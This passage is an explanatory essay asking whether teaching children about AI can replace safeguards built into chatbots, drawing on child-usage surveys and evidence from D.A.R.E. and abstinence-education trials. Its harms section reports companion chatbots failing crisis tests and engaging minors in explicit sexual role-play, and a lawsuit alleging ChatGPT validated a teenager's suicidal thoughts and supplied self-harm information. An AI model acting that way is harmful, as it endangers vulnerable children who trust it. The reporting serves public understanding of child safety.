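# Can teaching children about AI replace safeguards built into AI products?

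## Education, safeguards and the harms at stake

People are trying to protect children from the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by teaching them to avoid those dangers and by changing AI products. Governments, schools and AI companies pay for lessons in AI literacy, which means knowing what AI systems do, where they fail and how to use them with judgment. Others, including the sponsors of several bills, want companies to make the products safe for children. Most of the argument concerns chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer messages in ordinary language. People disagree most sharply about companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend, partner or character.

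User-side education means lessons, campaigns and warnings that teach or inform children so that they can protect themselves, such as a school lesson that teaches 12-year-olds to close a chatbot app when the conversation turns sexual. A product safeguard is a feature or limit that the maker builds in to prevent harm whatever the child knows, such as a chatbot refusing sexual role-play with a 12-year-old.

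### What counts as a substitute

Education replaces a safeguard only if it prevents about as much harm when the safeguard is absent. That is a much stronger condition than doing some good, and an example with invented numbers makes the difference plain. Take 1,000 children and count how many come to harm in a year:

| | No safeguard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 100 | 40 |
| Lessons | 90 | 35 |

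The lessons here spare 10 children from harm when there is no safeguard and 5 when there is one, so they are worth adding to the safeguard. But if a government dropped the safeguard because schools now taught the lessons, the number of harmed children would rise from 35 to 90.

Trials of lessons usually compare taught and untaught children who all use the same products. Such a trial can measure the 10 or the 5, but not the gap between 90 and 40, which also requires measuring the safeguard's effect.

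Lessons would be the better choice if the safeguard were a filter that most children got round in a minute, since it might leave 95 of the children harmed. In principle, a child can also apply what she has learned to every product, including those with no built-in safeguards. Sometimes education is part of the safeguard, as with parental controls, which do nothing until a parent learns to switch them on.

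### How many children use chatbots, and for what

By the age of 11, most American children have tried a chatbot. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 by the institute's parent body, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. In that survey, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. An earlier survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with nearly half in the later October results. Differences in how the questions were worded may explain the gap.

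British figures are similar. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that eight in 10 children use chatbots, compared with about two thirds of adults. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, with their parents, in August and September, and 81% of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same 81% for ages 11 to 17, so the exact age range is uncertain.

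Most young people still do not use AI daily. Common Sense Media found that 24% of American 9- to 17-year-olds do, counting AI of any kind, including search summaries. Telecompaper reports a figure of 35% among British children who use chatbots. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that only 20% of those in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

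In Common Sense Media's March survey, the most common uses among children who used AI were fun (89%) and schoolwork (85%). Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) puts schoolwork use at 70% among all US teenagers. Among child users, 57% had asked about their health or body, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems.

Estimates of how many children use chatbots for company depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Gallup's study, 33% said they had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In Ofcom's, only 9% of child users said they used chatbots for company or for someone to talk to. Gallup's respondents were older and lived in many countries, but much of the difference probably comes from the wording. A teenager who asks a chatbot how to make up with a friend may not think of that as companionship.

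### The main harms

Emotional dependence is perhaps the most discussed harm, and the evidence for it is wide-ranging but lacks depth. Common Sense Media found that 20% of child users, and 42% of daily users, would find it somewhat or very hard to give up AI for a month. Of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, a quarter sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. Internet Matters (2025), a British online-safety organisation, found that 15% of child users would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person. Among vulnerable children, 16% said they used chatbots because they wanted a friend.

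Lonely children also use AI more. Among daily users, 54% told Common Sense Media that they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Gallup found a similar link between loneliness and AI companionship, but its researchers wrote that they could not tell which influences the other. Loneliness may lead children to use chatbots, time with chatbots may replace time with friends, or something else may cause both.

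The word "dependence" may overstate the problem. The question about a month without AI covered homework help as well as company. When the October survey asked children to name the one platform they could not live without, only 4% chose ChatGPT, while 66% of those aged 9 to 12 chose YouTube. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* summarises for California's school boards a survey in which 80% of teenagers who used companions still spent more time with their real-life friends than with the companions. The link with loneliness is well documented, but these surveys do not show that chatbots cause it.

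A chatbot's bad responses in a crisis are easy to demonstrate, because testers can pose as a suicidal teenager and record the answer. Companion chatbots have often failed such tests. The injuries that follow are much harder to count. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite a lawsuit that parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information related to self-harm. The lawsuit is a serious reason to look for more such cases, but it does not establish how common they are or what would have happened without the chatbot.

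Children's exposure to sexual content is well established, but its effects are not. In its March survey, Common Sense Media asked children who had used chatbots whether one had ever said or shown them something that "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age". Seventeen per cent said yes, but the question did not separate sexual material from other kinds, such as violence. A passage from Common Sense Media's 2025 work on AI companions, reproduced by the Californian children's mental health organisation CHC, describes explicit sexual role-play and dangerous advice, and calls the products unsuitable for minors. It also notes that younger teenagers trust companions significantly more than older teenagers do. Of the children in the March survey who had seen something inappropriate, 53% had not told a trusted adult, although that is what children are usually taught to do.

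Children also take false information as true. Only 35% of those in the March survey correctly rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones, though 21% claimed to know a lot about how AI works. The survey item is blunt, since current systems do get many facts right; the danger is in treating them as reliable judges. About one child in eight, and 27% of daily users, would take a question about health or the body to a chatbot before an adult. Misplaced trust is therefore well documented, but these surveys did not measure how often children come to harm by acting on wrong answers.

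Sexual deepfakes are fake images, made with AI, that show a real person naked or in a sexual act. When pupils make them of one another, the victim may never have used AI. Saha and colleagues describe a 2025 Spanish investigation of a 17-year-old accused of making and selling fake nude images of 16 female classmates. Police cases show that one pupil with the right software can harm many others, but not how common this is.

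### Active and passive protection

William Haddon, an American physician who became the first head of the federal road safety agency in 1966, distinguished between passive and active protection against injury, a distinction that fits these harms well. Passive protection, such as an airbag, works without any action by the person protected. Active protection needs such action each time, as with a seat belt, which the driver has to fasten on every trip, even when she is tired, drunk or late. Haddon reasoned that a measure fails more often the more people have to do to make it work, so designers should require as little of them as possible.

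Most real measures fall somewhere between the extremes. Age assurance, in the table below, means any method of establishing a user's age.

| Measure | Who must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | The child | Every time, from memory |
| On-screen warning | The child | Every time, with a reminder |
| Parental controls | A parent | At set-up, then upkeep |
| Age assurance by stated birthday | The child, honestly | At sign-up |
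| Age assurance by ID check | The child or a parent | Usually once |
| Age assurance by estimate from behaviour | Nobody, unless the estimate is wrong | – |
| Safe default settings | Nobody, unless someone turns them off | – |

A measure's place on this scale does not show whether it works. An airbag that does not inflate is passive and useless, and so is a content filter that misses most of what it should catch. An age check based on a stated birthday depends on the honesty of the child it is meant to stop. Some 9-year-olds use chatbots with a minimum age of 13, which suggests that this honesty is unreliable. Parental controls move the work from the child to the parent, so they help only if a parent takes it on. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 44% of children said that no parent or guardian had talked to them about using AI safely.

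The scale also suggests that lessons may be a more plausible substitute for safeguards against some harms than others. A child can check a doubtful fact when she is calm and has time, and some active protection seems unavoidable there because no maker can promise a chatbot that is never wrong. A child in a suicidal crisis would have to remember the lesson when her judgment is weakest. Dependence builds up over weeks, so there may be no single moment at which the lesson comes to mind. The target of a deepfake has nothing she can do or refuse to do to prevent it, so lessons could protect her only by persuading the classmate who might make the images not to.

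### How to read a prevention trial

These are guesses based on the structure of the problem. Testing them requires trials, and other fields have a long record of prevention trials.

A trial needs a control group of similar children who do not receive the programme. Without one, researchers can mistake changes that come with age for effects of the programme. In Common Sense Media's figures, chatbot use rises from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 77% at 16 and 17, so a researcher who followed only the pupils who took a course might conclude that the course had increased their chatbot use. Assigning children at random makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the programme, including characteristics nobody measured.

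In schools, researchers usually run cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole classes or schools at random, because taught children would pass the lesson on to untaught classmates. But classmates resemble each other, so 25 pupils from one class provide less information than 25 pupils from 25 schools. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of pupils per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. With classes of 25 and an ICC of 0.05, the divisor is 2.2, so 1,000 pupils provide about as much information as 455 independently sampled pupils. Without this correction, researchers are more likely to mistake noise for an effect.

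Trials often report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose untaught pupils average 50 on a scale of risky chatbot use, taught pupils average 48, and the standard deviation is 10. Then *d* is 2/10, or 0.2, which is small by convention. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of taught pupils do better than the average untaught pupil, compared with 50% if the teaching had no effect.

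Small effects can still matter. Suppose the worst-scoring tenth of untaught pupils are in real trouble. If the programme improves every pupil's score by 0.2 standard deviations, about 7% of taught pupils will score that badly instead of 10%. Sparing three children in every hundred would be a good result for a cheap lesson. But if the lesson replaced a safeguard that spared six, three more children in every hundred would be in real trouble.

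That calculation assumes that the shift lasts and that it is a shift in behaviour, and both assumptions often fail. Many programmes look best on the last day of the course, so the length of the follow-up matters. So does the number of pupils who drop out before it, since they are often the ones at higher risk. A lesson tries to change behaviour by changing mediators such as knowledge, skill or intention. The child has to learn the point, remember it, recognise the situation, want to act and manage to do so, and some of the effect is lost at each step. A test at the end of a course measures only the earliest of these steps. D.A.R.E., the American programme in which police officers taught children to refuse drugs, is the best-known example of why researchers need to measure the behaviour itself, in this case drug use. They also have to look for iatrogenic effects, harms that the programme itself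 causes, which a knowledge test cannot detect.

Rare harms are also hard to study. A universal programme, which everyone in a class or school receives, reaches mostly children who would have been fine without it. Even a large trial may therefore include no suicides, in which case a finding of "no difference" would mean very little. Researchers have to measure more frequent outcomes instead, such as suicidal thoughts or requests for help, and then argue that these are reasonable substitutes for the rare one.

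Safeguards deserve the same suspicion. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI, mostly from conferences on human-computer interaction, and sorted each countermeasure by whether it had been merely proposed, built or evaluated. For most risks they found only proposals. Where researchers had run evaluations, they had often measured technical performance, such as a component's accuracy, rather than whether children came to less harm. A filter's accuracy, like a pupil's test score, is an intermediate outcome, so researchers still have to measure harm to children directly.

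## D.A.R.E. and lessons in refusing drugs

Researchers have tested school drug lessons for more than 40 years, often measuring pupils' drug use as well as their knowledge. D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) is one of the most studied programmes and was for many years the most widely taught in the United States. It began in Los Angeles in 1983 as a joint project of the city's police and a school district.

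### The original programme

In D.A.R.E., a uniformed police officer taught a fifth- or sixth-grade class, with pupils aged about 10 to 12, for 45 to 60 minutes once a week for 17 weeks. *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E.® Program* (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994), a review for the research arm of the US Justice Department, lists the program's aims as teaching pupils about the effects of drugs and how to resist pressure from friends and the media, and building their self-esteem and decision-making skills. Officers trained for at least 80 hours over two weeks, and used role-play and workbooks as well as lectures.

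The lessons were based on the theory that a child who is offered a cigarette or a drink accepts because she fears losing face and does not know how to say no. If so, she needs refusal skills, meaning practised ways of turning down an offer, and the confidence to use them. *Skill vs. Disposition* (Hansen and McNeal, 2025) recounts how the designers of early drug programmes borrowed from social psychology. William McGuire had argued that a mild dose of persuasion can inoculate people against a stronger one, and Albert Bandura had studied self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can carry out an action.

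By the early 1990s, 52% of American school districts used D.A.R.E. in at least one school, about twice the share that used the next most common programme. By 2002 it operated in about 80% of districts, according to *Youth Illicit Drug Use Prevention* (2003), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The cost of D.A.R.E. is uncertain. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) cites a cost of at least $100 per pupil and federal spending that reached $750 million a year. The federal figure is hard to reconcile with GAO's account of fiscal year 2000, when the Justice Department paid about $2 million towards training officers and the Education Department could not say how much of its $439 million in state grants went to D.A.R.E. Much of the real cost was probably officers' time, paid for from local police budgets.

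### What the evaluations found

A meta-analysis by Ringwalt and colleagues, which other researchers usually cite as Ennett and colleagues (1994), combined the results of eight evaluations that had tested pupils as soon as the lessons ended. Pupils' knowledge about drugs improved by 0.42 standard deviations, and their social skills improved too. Drug use barely changed, with an average effect of 0.06, and only the reduction in tobacco use was statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance.

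GAO reviewed six evaluations of D.A.R.E., drawn from three studies in Kentucky, Colorado and Illinois, that had followed pupils for between 2 and 10 years. None found a significant difference in illicit drug use. Long follow-up matters because few 10-year-olds use drugs, so early results might understate a lesson's effect. By the tenth and twelfth grades, more than 30% of American pupils reported using marijuana in the past year, so an effective programme had much more drug use to prevent. In Kentucky and Illinois, D.A.R.E. pupils held stronger anti-drug attitudes and reported better resistance to peer pressure about a year after the lessons, but those gains faded.

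The longest follow-up came from Kentucky. Clayton and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of Drug Abuse Resistance Education (project DARE)*, randomly assigned 23 elementary schools to D.A.R.E. and used eight others for comparison. Lynam, Milich and colleagues (1999), in *Project DARE*, later resurveyed 1,002 of the pupils at age 20. The D.A.R.E. group did no better on any measure of drug use, drug attitudes or self-esteem. Pan and Bai estimated the effects at −0.05 for drug use and −0.09 for attitudes and social skills, with minus signs meaning that D.A.R.E. pupils did slightly worse.

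The comparison schools in Kentucky taught their own drug unit in health class, so both kinds of lesson may have worked equally well.

In Colorado and Illinois, however, where GAO mentions no such rival teaching, researchers found no lasting effect either.

Later meta-analyses agree. West and O'Neal (2004) pooled results for drug use alone, and *The Role of Law Enforcement Officers/Police in Drug Prevention within Educational Settings*, a review of police work in schools, lists their finding as null. Pan and Bai pooled 20 studies, using the longest follow-up from each, and found average effects of 0.05 on drug use and 0.10 on a mixed group of attitudes, self-esteem and social skills. An effect of 0.05 means that about 52% of D.A.R.E. pupils did better than the average pupil who had not taken the program.

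The average of 0.05 may be too high. The largest effect on Pan and Bai's list, 0.36, comes from a study with 28 pupils in its control group and no follow-up after the lessons ended. The other 17 studies that measured drug use average 0.03. Four of the studies analysed drug use with multilevel models, which account for similarities between classmates, and their effects (0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.05) average zero. Pan and Bai found that effects on attitudes and social skills also shrank with longer follow-up and more rigorous statistics.

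None of these researchers tested whether D.A.R.E. could replace drug laws or age limits on alcohol. The lessons could replace those rules only if they became many times more effective once the rules were gone, and nothing in the trials suggests they would.

### Why schools kept it

The people who ran drug education in schools thought D.A.R.E. worked. In a survey of school districts by Ringwalt and colleagues, 63% of drug-prevention coordinators rated D.A.R.E.'s effects on pupils as very satisfactory, while 23% gave other programmes that rating.

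Reason's *Futile Resistance* reports two explanations that Lynam and his colleagues offered for D.A.R.E.'s popularity. Everybody wants to stop children using drugs, so a programme with that aim is easy to support. Adults also see that most D.A.R.E. graduates stay out of trouble, and they give the programme the credit. Parents and teachers may overestimate how many children use drugs in the first place, according to Scientific American's *Why "Just Say No" Doesn't Work*. If a teacher expects 40 of her 100 pupils to try marijuana and 15 do, she will think the lessons kept 25 from trying it, even if only 15 would have tried it without them. A researcher interviewed for Salon's *Just say no to DARE* (2001) made the same point about officers' impressions.

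Politics also helped D.A.R.E. The same interviewee thought a politician who proposed defunding it would sound as if she favoured drug use. Long after the null results, Attorney General Jeff Sessions told a D.A.R.E. conference, "Your efforts work," according to Governing.

D.A.R.E.'s defenders also argued that the critics had evaluated an old curriculum. Richard Clayton, who led the Kentucky study, replied in Reason's *Drug Prevention Placebo* that the new one was only "a slightly changed curriculum", and GAO likewise describes the 1994 revision as modest. The defence is still hard to rebut, because a ten-year follow-up always evaluates lessons at least ten years old, so an organisation that revises its course every few years can dismiss every long-term result as out of date.

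An essay for the Bureau of Justice Assistance, an agency of the US Justice Department, argues that many places that kept D.A.R.E. had good reasons to. A town might value the chance for children to get to know a police officer, and Ringwalt and colleagues found a modest improvement in attitudes towards the police straight after the lessons. That could justify the officer's visits, but it doesn't show that they prevent drug use.

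### Why refusal training did so little

D.A.R.E. combined refusal practice with so much else that its failure does not show which part of the theory was wrong. The Adolescent Alcohol Prevention Trial, which Hansen and McNeal describe, taught two of the parts separately. Some pupils learned to resist pressure to drink. Others received normative education, which corrects exaggerated beliefs about how many of their peers drink and approve of drinking.

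The refusal training made pupils better at resisting pressure, but neither the training nor the improved skill had a significant effect on their substance use. Normative education did reduce use. Pupils who received it reported fewer offers of substances and came to believe that their peers disapproved of substance use. A path analysis, which breaks an effect into steps, linked the changed beliefs to the change in behaviour.

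One likely reason is that many children who drink do so because they want to, or because they want to do what they think everyone else does, not because they failed to refuse. If a girl believes that half her class drinks, when only a tenth does, practice in saying no will not remove her motive for accepting a drink. Rehearsing refusals may even make her think that offers are common. *All Stars Plus*, a set of 11 lessons on goals, decisions and refusal, seems to have been designed with this risk in mind. Teachers told pupils not to expect much pressure, because few of their peers used drugs.

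Many children are also already confident that they can refuse. Hansen and McNeal surveyed 630 pupils, most of them 12 or 13, before and after a school programme called *All Stars*. Untaught pupils rated their ability to refuse at 8.65 out of 10 before the programme and 8.71 after it. Those who took the extra lessons went from 8.80 to 8.85. Saying on a questionnaire that you can refuse is much easier than refusing a drink at a party, and the researchers did not assign classes at random. Still, the lessons were meant to improve a skill that most pupils thought they already had.

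Other teams have reported similar results. Life Skills Training, a long-running American programme, teaches decision-making, coping and social skills alongside facts about substance use. Its developers found that it had reduced smoking by changing pupils' beliefs about how common and acceptable smoking was, rather than by improving those skills. In the Midwest Prevention Project, better communication skills appeared to increase substance use.

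*Unplugged*, a European school programme, is a counterexample, because improved refusal skills accounted for part of its benefit. The evidence against skills training also depends heavily on the work of William Hansen, who worked on the Adolescent Alcohol Prevention Trial and *All Stars* and co-wrote the 2025 paper that reviews them. The Life Skills Training result is particularly useful because it came from a different group.

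### How much a better skill can change behaviour

A simple rule limits how far a programme can change behaviour by improving a mediator such as refusal skill:

effect on behaviour ≈ effect on the mediator × strength of the mediator's link to behaviour

If lessons raise refusal skill by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of skill reduces drug use by 0.2 standard deviations, then the lessons reduce drug use by 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 standard deviations. If either number is zero, so is the product. In Hansen and McNeal's equation, this product is the numerator, and the denominator adjusts for uncertainty in the two estimates.

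Hansen and McNeal took the strength of each link from pooled data on 25 research projects in which pupils reported their use of alcohol, cigarettes and marijuana. The table applies the rule to their average correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Mediator | Correlation with drug use | Effect on use if the mediator improves by 0.5 | Improvement needed for an effect of 0.2 |
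|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making skill | 0.140 | 0.07 | 1.43 |
| Goal-setting skill | 0.171 | 0.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal skill | 0.181 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| Beliefs about peers' use | 0.283 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Belief that drugs would spoil one's plans | 0.322 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Intention not to use | 0.506 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A programme that worked only by improving refusal skill would have to raise that skill by 1.1 standard deviations to achieve even a small effect of 0.2. The average pupil would then be more skilled than about 86% of untaught peers. Changing intentions by 0.4 standard deviations would achieve the same effect.

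The rule also fits D.A.R.E. reasonably well. Multiplying an improvement of 0.10 in attitudes and skills by links of 0.14 to 0.51 gives an effect on drug use of 0.01 to 0.05.

But correlations are not causal effects, and the one for intentions is especially suspect. A pupil who already drinks is unlikely to say she intends not to, so the drinking may explain the intention. Older friends who drink could also explain both. If only half of the 0.506 correlation is causal, an improvement of 0.5 in intentions would improve behaviour by 0.13 instead of 0.25. Getting a class to sign a pledge may also change what pupils say they intend without changing what they will do.

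A weak correlation can also understate how well refusal skill protects children, because those who receive the most offers may also get the most practice in refusing them. The Adolescent Alcohol Prevention Trial is therefore stronger evidence than the table. It taught children the skill, then checked whether their behaviour changed, and found no change.

### D.A.R.E.'s replacements

D.A.R.E. America, the non-profit organisation that runs the programme, has since tried to use this research. In the 2000s it took part in tests of a new curriculum, *Take Charge of Your Life*. Its design addressed most of the critics' complaints. GAO reported while the study was under way that the revised middle-school lessons gave more time to the consequences of drug use, resistance skills and beliefs about peers' drug use. Pupils spent more time in small-group discussion and role-play, and the researchers were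 trying out officers as facilitators instead of instructors.

Sloboda and colleagues (2009) found more drinking and smoking among pupils who had taken the course than among those who had not, and the review of police work in schools lists their study among those with negative effects. The reason is unclear, but one guess is that correcting beliefs about peers backfired with pupils who had assumed that nobody drank. A lesson can do harm even when it targets a better mediator.

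D.A.R.E. America then looked for a programme that was already supported by evidence. According to Scientific American's *The New D.A.R.E. Program*, D.A.R.E.'s scientific advisers chose *keepin' it REAL* from more than 200 entries on a federal registry. REAL stands for "refuse, explain, avoid, leave". In each of the ten lessons, the officer speaks for only about eight minutes, leaving pupils more time to practise making decisions together.

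The registry evidence did not fully apply to D.A.R.E. Beamon, Henson and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity of D.A.R.E. Officers’ Delivery of “keepin’ it REAL”*, explain that the promising studies concerned middle-school pupils with ordinary classroom teachers, whereas D.A.R.E. uses police officers and often teaches younger children. When researchers compared a fifth-grade version with a control group, they found no preventive effect. The elementary course does not include the four REAL strategies and spends more time on decision-making and bullying.

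Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023), working under a contract with D.A.R.E. America, reported more favourable results in *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum*. They surveyed 6,122 fifth-graders before the lessons. A year after that survey, 1.8% of the remaining D.A.R.E. pupils had drunk alcohol in the past 30 days, compared with 9.7% of the controls. The vaping rates were 0.7% and 1.3%, respectively.

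Those controls were not children. Hansen and colleagues computed them from surveys in 25 earlier studies, in four steps:

1. They scored each pupil from 0 to 10 on attitudes, intentions, beliefs about peers and ease of refusing.
2. They found the percentile that matched her score and age in the older data.
3. They assumed that an untaught child would stay on that percentile as she grew older, while the typical score for it declined.
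4. They converted the predicted score and age into a probability of drinking.

One girl, aged 10 years and 7 months, scored 8.97, which put her at the 41st percentile. A virtual child at that percentile would score 8.73 ten months later, and the formula's estimate of her chance of having drunk alcohol in the past month rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

The share of pupils who reported drinking hardly changed during the study, from 1.7% at the start to 1.8% at follow-up. Almost all of the apparent benefit therefore comes from a rise that the algorithm predicted but that did not happen. The lessons may have prevented it. But the study ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, when many children were seeing less of their friends, and the older data could not reflect that. The algorithm also overestimated drinking before the lessons began, predicting 2.4% when the actual figure was 1.7%.

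The key correlation, between the psychological score and drinking, was also weak at this age. It was −0.149 among these fifth-graders, compared with −0.524 in the older data. This is another reason for caution about the mediation rule, since a link measured in teenagers may barely exist among 10-year-olds.

Only 1,486 pupils, or 24% of the original group, provided usable follow-up surveys. Most of the loss came from schools that closed or could not take part, which is less worrying than drinkers choosing to drop out, but the pupils who remained were slightly less inclined towards drug use from the start. Real control groups have become hard to recruit, as Hansen and colleagues say, but their study is still weak evidence that officers delivering *keepin' it REAL* prevent drinking, and the comparison with real untaught fifth-graders is evidence against this.

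Results from Brazil are also discouraging. *Programa Educacional de Resistência às Drogas e à Violência*, Brazil's version of D.A.R.E., reaches about 40% of the country's schools. *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program* summarises a comparison with control groups in which neither the fifth- nor the seventh-grade course prevented drug use. The seventh graders became more likely to say they would smoke in future or accept marijuana.

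D.A.R.E. remains large all the same. By Hansen and colleagues' count, more than 6,000 American police agencies teach it to over 1.2 million pupils.

### Programmes with better results

Drug lessons can work better than D.A.R.E. did. Ringwalt and colleagues compared D.A.R.E. with 16 interactive programmes for pupils of the same age, in which children discussed and practised with one another instead of mainly listening to an adult. The interactive programmes had larger effects on drug use, attitudes and social skills. Some of that advantage may come from closer supervision by researchers, which ordinary schools might not match.

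*Life Skills Training* and *Unplugged* reduced substance use in trials. *Project Northland*, an American programme that teaches pupils about peer influence and corrects their beliefs about drinking, reduced alcohol use. Hansen and McNeal point out that such programmes seldom improve pupils' attitudes. Anti-drug attitudes normally weaken during adolescence, and a successful course slows the decline.

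However, a program that works in one country may not work in another. *#Tamojunto* was a Brazilian adaptation of *Unplugged*. One analysis found that it did not affect drug use through any of the attitudes and skills it targeted, and another found that it increased the use of multiple drugs by weakening pupils' decision-making skills. Its designers then revised the program to give more attention to beliefs about peers. The new version, *#Tamojunto2.0*, indirectly reduced drinking and binge drinking by making pupils' beliefs about alcohol more negative.

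The most encouraging recent review, *Effectiveness of School-Based Integrated Mental Health and Substance Use Prevention Programs* (Shin and Hong, 2026), covers ten randomised trials of courses that combine drug education with subjects such as managing stress and seeking help. Across four pooled studies, the odds ratio for alcohol outcomes was 0.56. At that ratio, if 20% of pupils drank without a course, about 12% would drink with one, a far larger effect than D.A.R.E. ever had.

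The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.37 to 0.86, and the four studies measured different outcomes, from starting to drink to high-risk drinking. For other substances, including cannabis and tobacco, the pooled effect was not statistically significant. The long-term interval for binge drinking ran from 0.07 to 1.93, which is compatible with anything from a very large reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. The pupils were also 13 to 18, older than most D.A.R.E. classes, so more of them were at an age when drinking starts.

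Hansen and McNeal read the wider set of recent reviews less optimistically. Many of those reviews found no consistent benefit from school programmes, and correcting beliefs about peers was one of the few approaches with consistently positive results. Refusal skills are still taught despite this. Hong and Shin (2026), in *Review of the Characteristics of School-Based Integrated Mental Health and Substance Use*, found resistance skills in six of the ten programmes they examined, usually alongside several other components. Trials of whole programmes cannot show whether the resistance skills contribute anything. Researchers would have to test the same course with and without them.

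## Abstinence education

American schools have taught teenagers to refuse sex as well as drugs. In abstinence education, teenagers are taught to avoid the risks of sex by not having it, much as some adults now tell them not to use chatbots at all. This approach can be compared with contraception, a product that protects teenagers who have sex anyway.

### The trial that Congress ordered

In 1996 Congress set aside $50 million a year for abstinence courses, and states had to add $3 for every $4 they received. Each course had to make abstinence its "exclusive purpose", teach that people should wait for marriage and show pupils how to reject sexual advances. A year later Congress ordered an evaluation, which took nine years and cost $8 million, according to the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research group.

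In *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*, Trenholm, Devaney and colleagues (2007) tested courses in Powhatan (Virginia), Miami, Milwaukee and Clarksdale (Mississippi). They had asked officials and experts across the country to suggest promising programmes, so these four were probably better than average. Each offered more than 50 hours of teaching, about three times as much as the original D.A.R.E. Most pupils were 10 to 13 when they started.

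A lottery determined which of 2,501 children could take a course and which had only their school's usual classes. Four to six years later, when their average age was about 16, 2,057 of them answered a survey.

| Outcome | Offered a course | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Never had sex | 49% | 49% |
| No sex in the past 12 months | 56% | 55% |
| Sex in the past 12 months, always with a condom | 23% | 23% |
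| Sex in the past 12 months, sometimes with a condom | 17% | 17% |
| Sex in the past 12 months, never with a condom | 4% | 4% |
| Four or more partners so far | 17% | 16% |
| Average age at first sex, among those who had had it | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Ever pregnant, or got someone pregnant | 10% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about four percentage points in the share of participants who had never had sex, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

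The test may not have been fair in Miami and Milwaukee, where schools already taught a good deal of sex education and many pupils who won a place never took it up. But the courses did no better in Powhatan and Clarksdale, where attendance was compulsory and schools taught little else on the subject. In Powhatan, 38% of both taught pupils and controls had never had sex. In Clarksdale, 53% of taught pupils and 57% of controls had never had sex.

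In testimony to the Hawaii State Legislature (2009), a witness objected that the survey came years after the lessons and that nothing had reinforced them in between. The objection is reasonable for Clarksdale, where the course ended in sixth grade, but Powhatan's continued into tenth grade. If the lessons had delayed sex for a year or two before wearing off, fewer of the pupils who took them would have had sex by, say, age 14. Trenholm and colleagues tried various age cut-offs and found no difference at any.

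### What the pupils learned

The courses slightly improved pupils' knowledge of sexually transmitted diseases. The survey listed 13 diseases and asked which ones spread through sex. Pupils who took a course got 69% right and controls got 67%, a statistically significant difference. Most of the gain came from Powhatan, where the scores were 83% and 75%, yet the Powhatan course had no effect on whether pupils had sex.

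Pupils taught abstinence also had less confidence in condoms. Twenty-one per cent of them wrongly said that condoms never prevent HIV, compared with 17% of controls. For herpes and human papillomavirus, the figures were 23% of taught pupils and 15% of controls. Condom use was the same in both groups, although critics of abstinence education had feared that it would make pupils less careful when they did have sex.

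The courses changed pupils' attitudes but not their behaviour. A year in, the pupils taking them were more supportive of abstinence, though no better at refusing. At the final survey, 43% of those offered a place in Milwaukee expected to wait until marriage, compared with 33% of controls, but they were no more likely to have abstained so far (60% and 62%). The difference in expectations may be a fluke, since it was the only significant one among a dozen such comparisons. If it is real, it is a reason to distrust intentions as a measure of success, even though intentions had the strongest correlation with behaviour in the drug research.

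Friends may explain part of the failure. According to ASPE's *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*, the US health department's summary of the trial, pupils whose friends supported abstinence were more likely to abstain later. Nearly all pupils had such friends at the start. Four years later, the typical pupil said only two of her five closest friends still supported it. A course that ends when pupils are 12 can do little about what their friends think three years later.

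### A course that did delay sex

The best result for abstinence education came from a trial that John Jemmott, Loretta Jemmott and Geoffrey Fong published in 2010. They recruited 662 pupils, aged 10 to 15, from four schools in low-income African American neighbourhoods, according to *Teaching Teens About Abstinence May Delay Sexual Activity, Reduce Risk Behaviors* from NIMH, the government institute that funded the trial. They randomly assigned each pupil to one of five courses. One taught abstinence in eight hours, over two weekend sessions. Another taught safer sex, two "comprehensive" courses taught both, and a control course covered diet, exercise and other health topics.

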